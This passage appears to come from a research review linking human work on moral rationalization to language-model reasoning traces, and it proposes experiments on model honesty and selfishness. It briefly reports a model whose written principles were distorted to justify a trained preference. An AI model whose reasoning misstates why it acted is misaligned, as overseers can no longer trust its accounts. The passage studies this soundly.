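On this view, a person who thinks alone about a profitable lie will mostly build a case for what she already wants to do. Someone who has to convince a skeptical friend may do better, because the friend will look for weak points. The view fits the finding that people seldom change their first answer. Leibo and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a memory task removed people's rationalizations but left their moral judgments unchanged, as we would expect if the judgments did not depend on those reasons.

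Chuma and colleagues apply the view to language models, which they say produce justifications without the evaluation that normally disciplines reasoning. That description fits Howe and Carroll's model, which distorted written principles to match what it had learned, but not GPT-4o, which switched away from its usual choice after reasoning. Yuan and colleagues also found that traces often read like balanced overviews of both options rather than arguments for one.

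De Neys's recent work on defining deliberation suggests a more precise question: does a trace control, generate or justify a response? GPT-4o replaced its first answer when told to reflect, a model solving the bat-and-ball problem generates a new answer, and Howe and Carroll's model justified a trained preference. Calling all three "System 2" would hide these differences. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, warn that having System 1 and System 2 features doesn't give an AI system scientific validity from psychology, partly because psychologists disagree about what those features are.

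### Hypotheses that researchers can carry over

The human research is more useful for designing experiments on models than for predicting how they will behave. The table lists four ideas that researchers could test by comparing the same model under different conditions.

| Idea from human research | Experiment on a model | Result that would support the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Excuses make selfish choices easier | Show or hide the other player's payment, and have the model answer at once or reason first | Reasoning increases selfish choices mainly when the payment is hidden |
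| People hesitate to hurt a concrete victim | Keep the lie and its profit the same, but change who loses | The effect of reasoning on honesty depends on the victim |
| Close choices take longer | Vary the return on contributions in a public goods game | Traces are longest where the model is nearly indifferent, whichever option it then chooses |
| Deliberation weakens habits | Train copies of a model in cooperative or uncooperative games, then give them a one-shot game | The copies differ less after reasoning than when they answer at once |

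For the experiment on excuses, the model would need a free way to find out the hidden payment, as Dana's dictators had. The researcher could then see whether the model avoids the information and whether it cites its ignorance as a reason in its trace. The prompt should also state a goal, because a model that has inferred it should maximize its points doesn't need an excuse.

An example from Köbis and colleagues would suit the experiment on victims. A customer pays for a $3 cappuccino with a $5 bill, and a sleepy cashier gives $17 in change, as if for a $20 bill. The customer could ask a model whether to return the extra $15. The cashier has to make up the loss in one version, and a large company absorbs it in the other. Yuan and colleagues varied how much the person asking would lose by being honest, so varying who loses from the lie would be a natural next step.

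Even if models passed all four tests, some inferences would remain unjustified. A developer can't work out how many tokens a model should use from how a delay affects an angry responder. References to guilt or fairness in a trace don't show that the model feels guilty or is resisting temptation, and Yuan and colleagues warn against using their findings to attribute human-like intent to models. A model's behavior also can't settle the dispute about people. GPT-4o's sharp drop in cooperation is not evidence that humans are intuitively cooperative, because a model could produce the same drop by repeating what economists have written about the game.
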